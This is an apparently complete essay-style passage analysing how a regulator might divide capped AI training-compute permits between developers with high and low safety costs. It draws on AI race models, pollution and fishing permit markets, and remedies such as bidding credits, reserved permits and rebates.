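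The third claim is about which developer to help when one gets more performance from its compute than the other. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is safer whenever greater performance makes safety harder to achieve. When every developer can cause one, helping the more productive developer is safer only if performance makes safety much harder. If performance makes safety only slightly harder, this help widens the gap and pushes the other developer to cut corners on safety. In one example, the more productive developer was twice as good at turning compute into performance, and the discount was 50%. When performance made safety very hard to achieve, the best policy was to help neither developer.

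Good algorithms can also raise a developer's safety cost, so in some cases this claim is a reason to give the high-cost developer more compute.

The fourth claim seems the most relevant to permits, but it is easy to overstate. If two developers are equally good at safety work but disagree about how much it costs, helping the one who expects higher costs is safer when their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the gap is smaller, helping the one who expects lower costs can be safer. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large gap does not guarantee that helping the one who expects higher costs is safer.

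Jensen and colleagues also studied developers that expect to lose different amounts in a disaster. In many cases, it was safer to help the developer that expected to lose less. Without help, that developer would cut corners to keep up, while its more careful rival would sacrifice less safety if it fell behind.

These results do not translate directly into a rule for permits. A discount helps one developer without reducing the other's compute, whereas giving one developer a permit under a cap leaves fewer for the other. None of the four claims covers a developer that really is worse at safety work. The model also assumes complete information, meaning that the government knows each developer's productivity and beliefs. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research the question of how much is lost when developers can hide their preferences, a problem that a permit regulator would face from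 the start.

### Efficient or careless?

Suppose one developer reports a safety cost of 2 and its rival reports 4. The first developer may have better tools, it may underestimate how hard safety is, or it may know that its tests miss dangerous behaviour and not care. An efficient auction gives that developer 6 permits in all three cases.

If the regulator could check safety perfectly, an overconfident developer would mostly hurt itself. Suppose its real cost is 4. It buys 6 permits at a price of 2, expecting a profit of 18, but earns a profit of only 6 after doing the required safety work. If the checks are imperfect, it may never do all of that work, and other people may suffer.

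Suppose the low-cost developer's work passes the regulator's checks but leaves a hidden harm of 3 per unit of training, while the high-cost developer's work leaves none. With this harm included, the low-cost developer's next unit is worth 5 − *q* to society, and the high-cost developer's is worth 6 − *q*. A fully informed regulator would therefore give 4.5 permits to the low-cost developer and 5.5 to the high-cost one.

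A regulator that relies on reports cannot do this because, as we saw earlier, a developer that reports honestly never gets more permits for having a higher cost. Asking developers about the harm they cause would not help either. Jehiel and colleagues study buyers that privately know how much harm they would do to others. They prove that a buyer's chance of getting the object cannot depend on the harm it reports, because that harm does not change what the object is worth to it. A careful developer and a careless one with the same safety cost want the same permits at the same prices, so both would give whichever answer got them better terms.

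When one developer reports a cost of 2 and the other reports 4, the regulator's best option that keeps reports honest is to give each developer 5 permits. It could favour the high-cost developer slightly if it also withheld permits whenever both reported high costs, to make a high report less attractive. In this example, that would always lose more value than it gained.

| Division | Low-cost developer: permits | High-cost developer: permits | Total net value after hidden harm |
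|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator wants revenue and doesn't know about the harm | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Efficient auction that ignores the harm | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Best division using honest reports | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Fully informed regulator | 4.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

With the hidden harm, an equal split is worth 2 more than the efficient auction, rather than 1 less. The high-cost developer still gets half a permit fewer than a fully informed regulator would give it, even though the regulator here doesn't care about revenue. So if low costs tend to come with enough hidden harm, the high-cost developer can lose permits even without the regulator's revenue motive, which was needed earlier.

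In the example, the high-cost developer should get more permits than its rival only if the hidden harm is more than 2 per unit, the difference between their safety costs. The regulator also has to know that low costs and harm go together. Suppose instead that half of low-cost developers are careless and the other half are simply efficient. The regulator then expects a harm of 1.5 per unit from a developer that reports a cost of 2, so it should treat that developer as if its cost were 3.5. It gives the low-cost developer 5.25 permits and the high-cost one 4.75.

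The high-cost developer gets 0.75 fewer permits than a fully informed regulator would give it if its rival is careless and 0.75 more if its rival is efficient, so on average it loses nothing. The efficient low-cost developer gets 5.25 permits instead of 6 because the regulator suspects it may be careless. It would therefore have good reason to welcome an audit that could distinguish it from a careless developer.

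### Fewer developers, slower race?

Permits might also affect how fast developers race. Three papers from 2026 present models in which developers compete while sharing the risk of a disaster that would end profits for all of them. None of the models includes permits or a fixed amount of compute to divide, so their implications for permits are a matter of interpretation.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates for the industry.

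The paper measures a developer's reluctance to slow down by how much an extra month must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of disaster added up over time, before the developer will accept the delay. With *N* developers, this amount is:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the developers stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

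| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The comparison also assumes that an extra developer adds no risk unless the developers speed up. If every developer adds its own risk, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

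Excluding a developer from a permit scheme leaves more compute for the others, whereas in Gan's model each developer keeps its own compute when the number of developers changes. So although the table seems to favour exclusion, which the revenue-seeking regulator chose when low safety costs were common, that result may not apply to permits. Gan mentions a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that is closer to a cap. In that model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers also shifts resources towards speed.

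In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two rivals will develop a technology before they stop for good. In their model, only the more advanced developer's technology creates risk. If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, they will go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a developer tied with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stop then too.

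Removing a competitor could make a large difference to how far developers take the technology, or hardly any, depending on the market. In one example, better technology lowers production costs, and the two limits are 0.51 and 0.59, so competition takes the technology at most about 15% further. In another, profits depend on being ahead of the rival, and the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 for one set of the paper's values.

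If developers are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. A public register of permits could help by showing how much training each developer is allowed to do, provided the regulator can enforce those limits.

### When a lead makes restraint harder

Developers in the third model can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate and that disaster is possible only if the more capable developer gets ahead of that knowledge. The developers race when the potential risk is low. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium, but constantly racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

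A developer that is ahead has to decide whether to let the other catch up. It can limit itself to the fastest safe speed until the two are level, after which both continue at that speed, or it can race ahead and keep its lead.

Suppose a developer racing at full speed gains 1 unit of capability per period, and safety improves half as fast. A developer's profit is multiplied by *e*² (about 7.4) for each unit of capability it gains and divided by *e* (about 2.7) for each unit its rival gains. The discount rate is 3 per period, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The developers can sustain restraint if the risk is at least 0.5 per period, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is above 1.

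At a risk of 0.9, a leader whose capability is level with safety will wait if its rival is less than about 0.29 units behind, but prefers to race if the gap is larger. Above a risk of 1, it waits however far behind the rival is. Dividing permits in a way that gives one developer a clear lead could therefore lead that developer to race instead of waiting at intermediate levels of risk, even though the cap is unchanged.

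Hidden progress causes a similar problem. If developers see each other's models only at deployment, one can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers, the developers can sustain restraint only if the delay is less than about 0.6 of a period.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a small lead for one developer can make a disaster more likely, while a very large lead makes it less likely. A regulator should therefore not assume that giving one developer somewhat more permits than the other would reduce the risk, even if giving it all of them would be safe. A 7–3 split, for example, might give the low-cost developer a lead worth racing to keep while leaving the high-cost developer enough permits to threaten that lead.

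### Where the race models disagree

The models differ on whether stronger competition always speeds up the race. In Gan's model, developers race harder when arriving early does more to win the prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, competition can make restraint easier, because developers gain less when both race if each one's progress does more damage to the other's profit. In the example above, if a rival's next unit of capability reduced profit by a factor of *e*¹·⁵ (about 4.5) instead of *e*, the developers could sustain restraint at a risk of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

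The models also differ on whether one developer's restraint is useful. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the common-rule pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction a common rule would. In *Racing to Ruin*, if one of two developers stops at the upper limit, its rival stops immediately. Gan's developers each choose one research share and keep it, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's models watch each other and respond. Real developers respond to each other, but they do not see everything their rivals do.

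The most important disagreement for dividing permits is about where the risk comes from. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced developer creates risk. The largest developer gets 5 units of compute if the 10 permits are split equally, 6 under the efficient allocation, and 7 when the regulator wants revenue. The low-cost developer would use 8 if it had no rival. Giving one developer more permits may therefore reduce the pressure to race but also allow a more powerful model.

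Suppose each unit of compute the largest developer uses causes 2 units of harm to other people, and the smaller developer's training causes none. Moving a permit to the low-cost developer then gains at most 2 and causes harm of 2, so a fully informed regulator would choose an equal split. A regulator that didn't know the developers' costs could choose the same split, so the high-cost developer would lose nothing from the regulator's ignorance.

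If every developer can cause a disaster, as in Gan's model and one version of Jensen and colleagues' model, an equal split no longer has this advantage. The regulator then has to consider how careful each developer is and how the others will respond, and the models give no simple rule for doing so.

Limiting all developers at once has more support than reducing their number. In Gan's numbers, going from three developers to two reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three reduces it to 6%. A compute cap differs somewhat from that rule, because developers could still compete by improving their algorithms or by using all their permits as soon as they received them. The regulator could prevent that early use by releasing permits gradually during the year.

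## What counts as a disadvantage, and what other permit systems show

A high-cost developer that complains about its permits could mean that it has fewer than its rival, that it has fewer than the efficient allocation would give it, that it lost more from the cap than its rival did, or that the scheme treats it unfairly whatever the numbers are.

One of these complaints can be true while the others are false. In the running example, an auction with honest bids gives the high-cost developer 4 permits and its rival 6, so it has fewer than its rival but still gets the efficient number. A regulator that wants revenue gives it 3, which is fewer than its rival gets and fewer than the efficient number. An equal split gives it 5, which is the same as its rival and more than the efficient number. As the example with substitute permits showed, the number of permits is also a poor guide to who lost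 money.

### How much each developer loses

Without a cap, the low-cost developer earns 32 and the high-cost developer earns 18. After a uniform-price auction, they earn 18 and 8. The low-cost developer loses more money (14 compared with 10), but the high-cost developer loses a larger share of its profit (56% compared with 44%).

This pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *m* be what a developer's first unit of compute is worth after safety costs, which is 8 for the low-cost developer and 6 for the high-cost one. Without a cap, a developer trains *m* units and earns *m*²/2. At a permit price of *p* it earns (*m* − *p*)²/2, so it loses:

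*mp* − *p*²/2

A larger *m* makes this loss bigger in money but smaller as a share of profit. So at any price that leaves both developers training, the low-cost developer loses more money, while the high-cost developer loses a larger percentage of its profit. A developer with ordinary safety costs but a less promising model would be in the same position as the high-cost developer, so the percentage is a poor measure of how safety costs in particular affect a company.

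| Scheme | Low-cost developer's loss | High-cost developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator wants revenue | 24 (75%) | 18 (100%) |
| Uniform-price auction, honest bids | 14 (44%) | 10 (56%) |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 4 (13%) | 4 (22%) |
| Free permits in proportion to past training, with trading | 2.6 (8%) | 1.4 (8%) |
| Equal free permits, with trading | 4 (13%) | 0 |

With equal free permits, the high-cost developer loses nothing, because it sells one permit for 2, which exactly offsets what it loses by training less. The low-cost developer could reasonably call this unfair, since it does safety work more cheaply and bears the whole cost of the cap. The government cannot fully protect both, because at a price of 2 the high-cost developer needs 5 free permits to earn what it earned before, the low-cost developer needs 7, and there are only 10.

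Equal shares may also be an unfair starting point. Bornstein and Bedi think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a smaller company such as Harvey AI. They would base initial allowances on what each company already uses. In the example, both developers lose about 8% of their profit when free permits are given in proportion to past training, which is one sensible meaning of equal treatment. But a new developer with no past training would get no free permits.

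All these losses are measured against a baseline that already includes the safety requirement. With neither the requirement nor the cap, each developer would train 10 units and earn 50. The requirement alone costs the low-cost developer 18 and the high-cost developer 32. Even in the auction, about three quarters of the high-cost developer's total loss of 42 comes from the requirement. A developer with high safety costs therefore has more to gain from finding cheaper ways to meet the requirement than from arguing about permits.

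### Fixed costs and exit

A percentage loss matters most when it decides whether a developer stays in business. Suppose each developer must also pay a fixed audit bill. The high-cost developer earns 8 in the auction, so a bill above 8 drives it out of business, while its rival can afford a bill of up to 18.

A fully informed regulator would keep the high-cost developer as long as its bill was below 14, the amount it adds to total net value before fixed costs. If the bill is between 8 and 14, the auction drives out a developer that was worth keeping. (This leaves out whatever customers gain from having two developers to choose from, which would make the case for keeping it stronger.)

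At a bill of 10, the high-cost developer leaves and total net value falls by 4. Its rival then has nobody bidding against it, so it gets 8 permits for free and its profit rises by 14. The government's revenue falls from 20 to zero unless it has set a minimum price. If the high-cost developer came back, it would lose money again because the price would return to 2.

So even a government that cares only about revenue may want to help the high-cost developer. It could give each developer one free permit, worth 2, and auction the other eight for a total of 16. The high-cost developer would then just break even. Each developer gets the free permit regardless of the cost it reports, so the permit gives nobody a reason to lie.

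More generous help can keep a developer operating for too long. Equal free permits leave the high-cost developer with 18 before fixed costs. If it must return the permits when it leaves, it will stay even with fixed costs of 16, although total net value would be 2 higher without it. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, it would make the right choice and leave, because its profit before fixed costs would be 14, exactly the amount its presence adds.

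### Does the reason for a high cost matter?

Most people would have more sympathy for a developer whose safety costs are high because it is new than for one whose costs are high because it neglected safety research for years. Economists can't determine how much sympathy either deserves, but they can offer some guidance on what form the help should take.

A developer may have to spend heavily on security because a hostile government keeps trying to steal its models. It has done nothing wrong, but its safety work does use more resources, so moving permits to it would reduce total net value. Giving it money would not. Bad luck is therefore a better reason to compensate a developer with money than to give it more permits.

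Relief for costs that a developer can reduce also weakens its incentive to reduce them. In a plain auction, a high-cost developer that cuts its cost from 4 to 2 gains 4.5. If the government reimbursed half of every developer's safety spending, it would gain only about 2.4 from the same improvement. This is a serious drawback of helping a developer whose costs are high because it has poor tools. The case for helping a small developer with a large fixed audit bill is stronger, because the government can pay part of the bill without changing the developer's cost per unit.

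The credit suggested earlier for a developer that does more than the law requires is really payment for a service rather than relief, and it would be due even if the developer's costs were low.

A regulator cannot easily see why a developer's costs are high, so it has to go by things it can check, such as the company's size, age or equipment. As a result, it will sometimes favour the wrong developer.

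### What pollution markets show

The best evidence comes from pollution permit markets, since there is no compute permit market to study. They can show whether permits reach the companies that value them most and whether free permits change what companies do. But because pollution permits are substitute permits, these markets can't show whether high-cost AI developers would end up with fewer permits.

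The American market for sulphur dioxide permits, which opened in 1995, is a warning about the first question. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) used power plants' records to estimate each plant's cost of reducing emissions. They compared the cheapest way of meeting the cap with a uniform limit on emission rates. They expected trading to save up to $784 million a year in the long run, or 43% of the uniform limit's cost.

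In the first two years, however, plants spent more than they would have under the uniform limit. They spent $832 million instead of $802 million in 1995, and $910 million instead of $777 million in 1996. There was little trading. Some plants needed time to change their fuel contracts, and some state regulators encouraged utilities to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, to protect local coal miners' jobs.

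Permits nevertheless sold for about $90, close to the price an efficient market would have produced. The utilities that traded set this price, so it gave no information about the many that stayed out. Likewise, a reasonable price for compute permits would not show that the right developers hold them.

Trading did save money later. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, modelled the choices of 761 coal-fired generating units in 2002 and estimated that trading saved about $200 million that year, which they consider a lower bound. But trading also moved pollution from thinly populated western areas to the east, where it harmed more people. Across all the plants in the programme, health damage was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher than if each plant had kept to its own allocation. The two figures cover different sets of plants, so one cannot be subtracted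 from the other. Permits that treat every unit of pollution as equally harmful can increase total harm when some units do more damage than others. Compute permits could have the same problem if one developer's training is more dangerous than another's.

Carlson and colleagues also found that the gains from trade shrink as companies' costs become more alike. Since 1985, better technology and cheaper low-sulphur coal had more than halved the cost of cutting emissions by switching fuel. Cheaper transport also narrowed the cost differences between plants by bringing that coal to plants far from the mines. If good safety tools spread among AI developers in the same way, it will matter less how the government divides the permits.

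### A lottery in Southern California

The best evidence on the second question, whether free permits change what companies do, comes from RECLAIM, the nitrogen oxide market that Southern California opened in 1994. Its regulators gave out permits for free. They assessed each facility's equipment, rather than relying on what companies said about their costs, and gave more permits to facilities that would find it harder to reduce emissions. A high-cost AI developer might ask for this kind of relief.

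The regulators worried that companies would all rush to buy permits at year's end, so they randomly assigned facilities to one of two yearly cycles starting six months apart. Because allocations fell each year, facilities on the later cycle had about 13% more permits in the first half of each calendar year. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008) used this random assignment to test whether having more permits made 360 facilities pollute more.

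When Fowlie and Perloff used only the differences in permits that the lottery created, they found that the number of permits a facility received had no significant effect on its emissions. Facilities with 10% more permits did emit 4–5% more, but regulators had given more permits to facilities that they expected to pollute more.

The result supports but does not prove the independence property, in which free permits change who profits without changing who pollutes. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions* (2004), had reported that allocations did affect emissions, particularly at firms for which trading was expensive. In the final version, published in 2013 and summarised in J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, the lottery gave some firms 15% more permits, again with no detectable effect, but the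 margin of error was too wide to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The lottery also changed only when permits arrived, not how many a facility received in total, so it cannot show whether a permanent grant of extra permits would affect a company's long-term investments.

Meng and Thivierge (2022), in *Do environmental markets improve allocative efficiency*, studied whether these markets put pollution where it was most valuable. They compared factories' revenue per unit of pollution, since large unexplained differences suggest that moving permits between factories would create value. By this measure, RECLAIM improved the allocation by 10 percentage points. They detected no improvement in a similar market in the eastern United States, possibly because it left older rules in place and ran only in summer.

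Firms with a single plant seem to have gained less from RECLAIM, although the estimate is imprecise. Early brokers also charged $150 per trade plus 3.5% of the trade's value. A compute permit would be worth far more than these fees, but a small developer might still find it harder than a large one to pay for people who understand the market.

### Fishing quotas and forecasts

Tradable fishing quotas are closer to conditional permits. A quota gives its owner the right to catch a certain amount of fish, but the owner still has to pay for a boat, fuel and crew, so someone with high costs will pay less for the quota. We should expect quotas to move to boats with lower costs, and owners with high fixed costs to sell and leave. Some fisheries cap how much quota one owner may hold to limit this kind of consolidation.

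Consolidation alone does not show that quotas have gone to the wrong owners. It is also easier to accept if the departing owners received their quotas for free, because they keep the money from selling them, whereas a developer that an auction drives out gets nothing. The initial ownership of permits may therefore matter more for fairness than who ends up using them.

A regulator deciding how much relief to offer will also have to rely on forecasts of safety costs, and governments have often overestimated what their rules would cost. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules and found that the forecast of total costs was too high for 14 and too low for only 3. Their 1999 working paper, which covered 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, had found 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates.

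These totals make forecasters look more biased than they were. Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less, so their benefits were probably smaller too. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution were too low about as often as too high, except under rules that used economic incentives, where they were consistently too high. Unforeseen new technology seems to be an important reason. In 1990, the government forecast that the sulphur trading programme would cost $2.3–5.9 billion a year, while Carlson and colleagues later put the lowest possible cost at about $1 billion.

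Most of these rules did not involve tradable permits of either kind, but their lesson still seems to apply to safety costs. A developer's claim to relief may be out of date within a year or two, as Anthropic's classifiers show. Relief should therefore end on a fixed date, because ending it when a developer's costs fall would give the developer a reason to keep them high.

### What each remedy costs

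Some remedies give a high-cost developer money, while others give it more permits. The results below assume that both developers bid honestly and take the price as given.

| Remedy | Low-cost developer: permits | Low-cost developer: profit | High-cost developer: permits | High-cost developer: profit | Government revenue | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain auction) | 6 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 46 |
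| Equal free permits, with trading | 6 | 28 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 46 |
| Credit of 1 per permit for the high-cost developer | 5.5 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 20.5 | 45.75 |
| Five permits reserved for the high-cost developer | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 | 45 |
| No developer may hold more than 5 | 5 | 22.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 45 |

Equal free permits help the high-cost developer most, and the regulator doesn't have to know which developer that is. But they cost the government 20 in revenue, half of which goes to a low-cost developer that needs no help. If raising a dollar in tax costs the public an extra 30 cents, replacing that revenue costs another 6, far more than the 1 gained by allocating permits efficiently instead of equally. Carlson and colleagues cite research finding that the similar burden from giving away sulphur permits was about as large as the savings from trading them.

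A bidding credit is a discount for chosen bidders. With a credit of 1 per permit, the high-cost developer bids higher, and the price rises from 2 to 2.5. The high-cost developer pays 1.5 after the credit and buys half a permit more. Government revenue rises slightly because the low-cost developer pays the full 2.5.

A credit for the high-cost developer raises revenue only if the regulator can tell which developer has high costs. The regulator discussed earlier also wanted revenue but could not tell, so it took permits away from the high-cost developer instead. If both developers qualify for the credit, the price rises by the amount of the credit and neither gains anything.

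Evidence from timber sales supports credits over reserved permits. A timber sale resembles a conditional permit, since the buyer still has to pay for cutting the trees. In *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, Athey, Coey and Levin (2013) modelled auctions held by the US Forest Service, which reserves some sales for small businesses. They estimated that these set-asides bring in more small businesses but substantially reduce both revenue and efficiency. They found that subsidising small bidders in open auctions would instead raise revenue and small firms' profits and avoid almost all of the efficiency loss, while larger firms would earn only slightly less.

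In the compute example, reserving 5 permits has the same effect as a credit of 2. But a credit is easier to keep small, and it leaves every permit open to competition. If only one developer were eligible for the reserved permits, it would have no reason to bid more than the minimum price.

In the example, a limit on holdings benefits both developers, including the large one it restricts. The low-cost developer can no longer bid for a sixth permit, so the price falls from 2 to 1 and the government loses half its revenue. A regulator should not assume that a large developer will oppose such a limit.

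### Rebates and company-specific allowances

If the government auctioned the permits and returned the money as an equal lump sum of 10 to each developer, the result would be the same as with equal free permits. A rebate for each unit trained would help nobody under a fixed cap, because developers would bid up the permit price by the amount of the rebate. Such rebates make more sense when only some participants receive them. Fowlie's *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits* describes American climate proposals that would have given free permits according to output, but only to industries with high energy use or emissions and strong foreign competition.

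Reimbursing half of each developer's safety spending has exactly the same effect on permits, profits and revenue as the bidding credit of 1. The regulator would not need to know in advance which developer had high costs, but it would have to check what each one spent, and developers would have less incentive to keep those costs down.

Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit. A developer would pay it before training or release and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. This rewards careful developers without anyone having to ask what their care costs. The deposit would be hardest on small companies that have to borrow the money, and a very serious accident could do more damage than any deposit would cover.

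Their main proposal, the scheme for scaling free permits mentioned earlier, caps the energy that companies use for inference, not training, because they fear that a cap on development would damage research. Company *i* receives an allowance of:

*A*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ × *B* × *C*ᵢ

Here *O*ᵢ is the amount of computing the company does, *B* is a benchmark for how much energy each operation should need, and *C*ᵢ is the company's assistance factor, normally 1. Suppose a company does 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 1 unit of energy per unit of computing. If its hardware needs 1.25, its allowance covers only 80 units of computing, and it has to buy more for the other 20. An assistance factor of 1.25 would raise the allowance enough to cover all 100.

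Bornstein and Bedi would raise the factor to discourage a company from moving abroad or to reward clean energy. They would lower it for dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic behaviour. They do not list high costs alone as a reason for assistance. A company with inefficient hardware would get help if it might move abroad, but otherwise would have to improve or pay.

Their model suggests that assistance changes a company's profit and not its behaviour. A company that uses *x* operations loses *x*⁻ᵏ from imperfect performance and pays *a* for each operation. If it can also buy or sell allowances at a price of *b* per operation, its best choice is:

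*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

The free allowance does not appear in this formula. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the company reduces its use from 10 operations to about 7.1, whatever the size of its free allowance. If the allowance covers more than about 8.3 operations, the company is better off than it would be without the scheme, because it can sell what it doesn't use.

The model covers a single year with a fixed permit price. The result could change over several years, because a company's allowance depends on how much computing it does. A company that expected more use now to bring more free allowances later would have less reason to economise. The formula also sets allowances one company at a time, so raising one company's factor raises the total number of allowances unless the regulator reduces another's.

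With a fixed cap on training compute, the regulator would have to make that reduction. Allocating free permits in proportion to past training would give the low-cost developer about 5.7 and the high-cost developer about 4.3. To give the high-cost developer the 5 it needs to avoid a loss, the regulator would have to set that developer's factor at about 1.17 and its rival's at 0.875. Both developers would have good reason to spend money lobbying over those two numbers, and the regulator would have to defend them without knowing what safety costs either developer.
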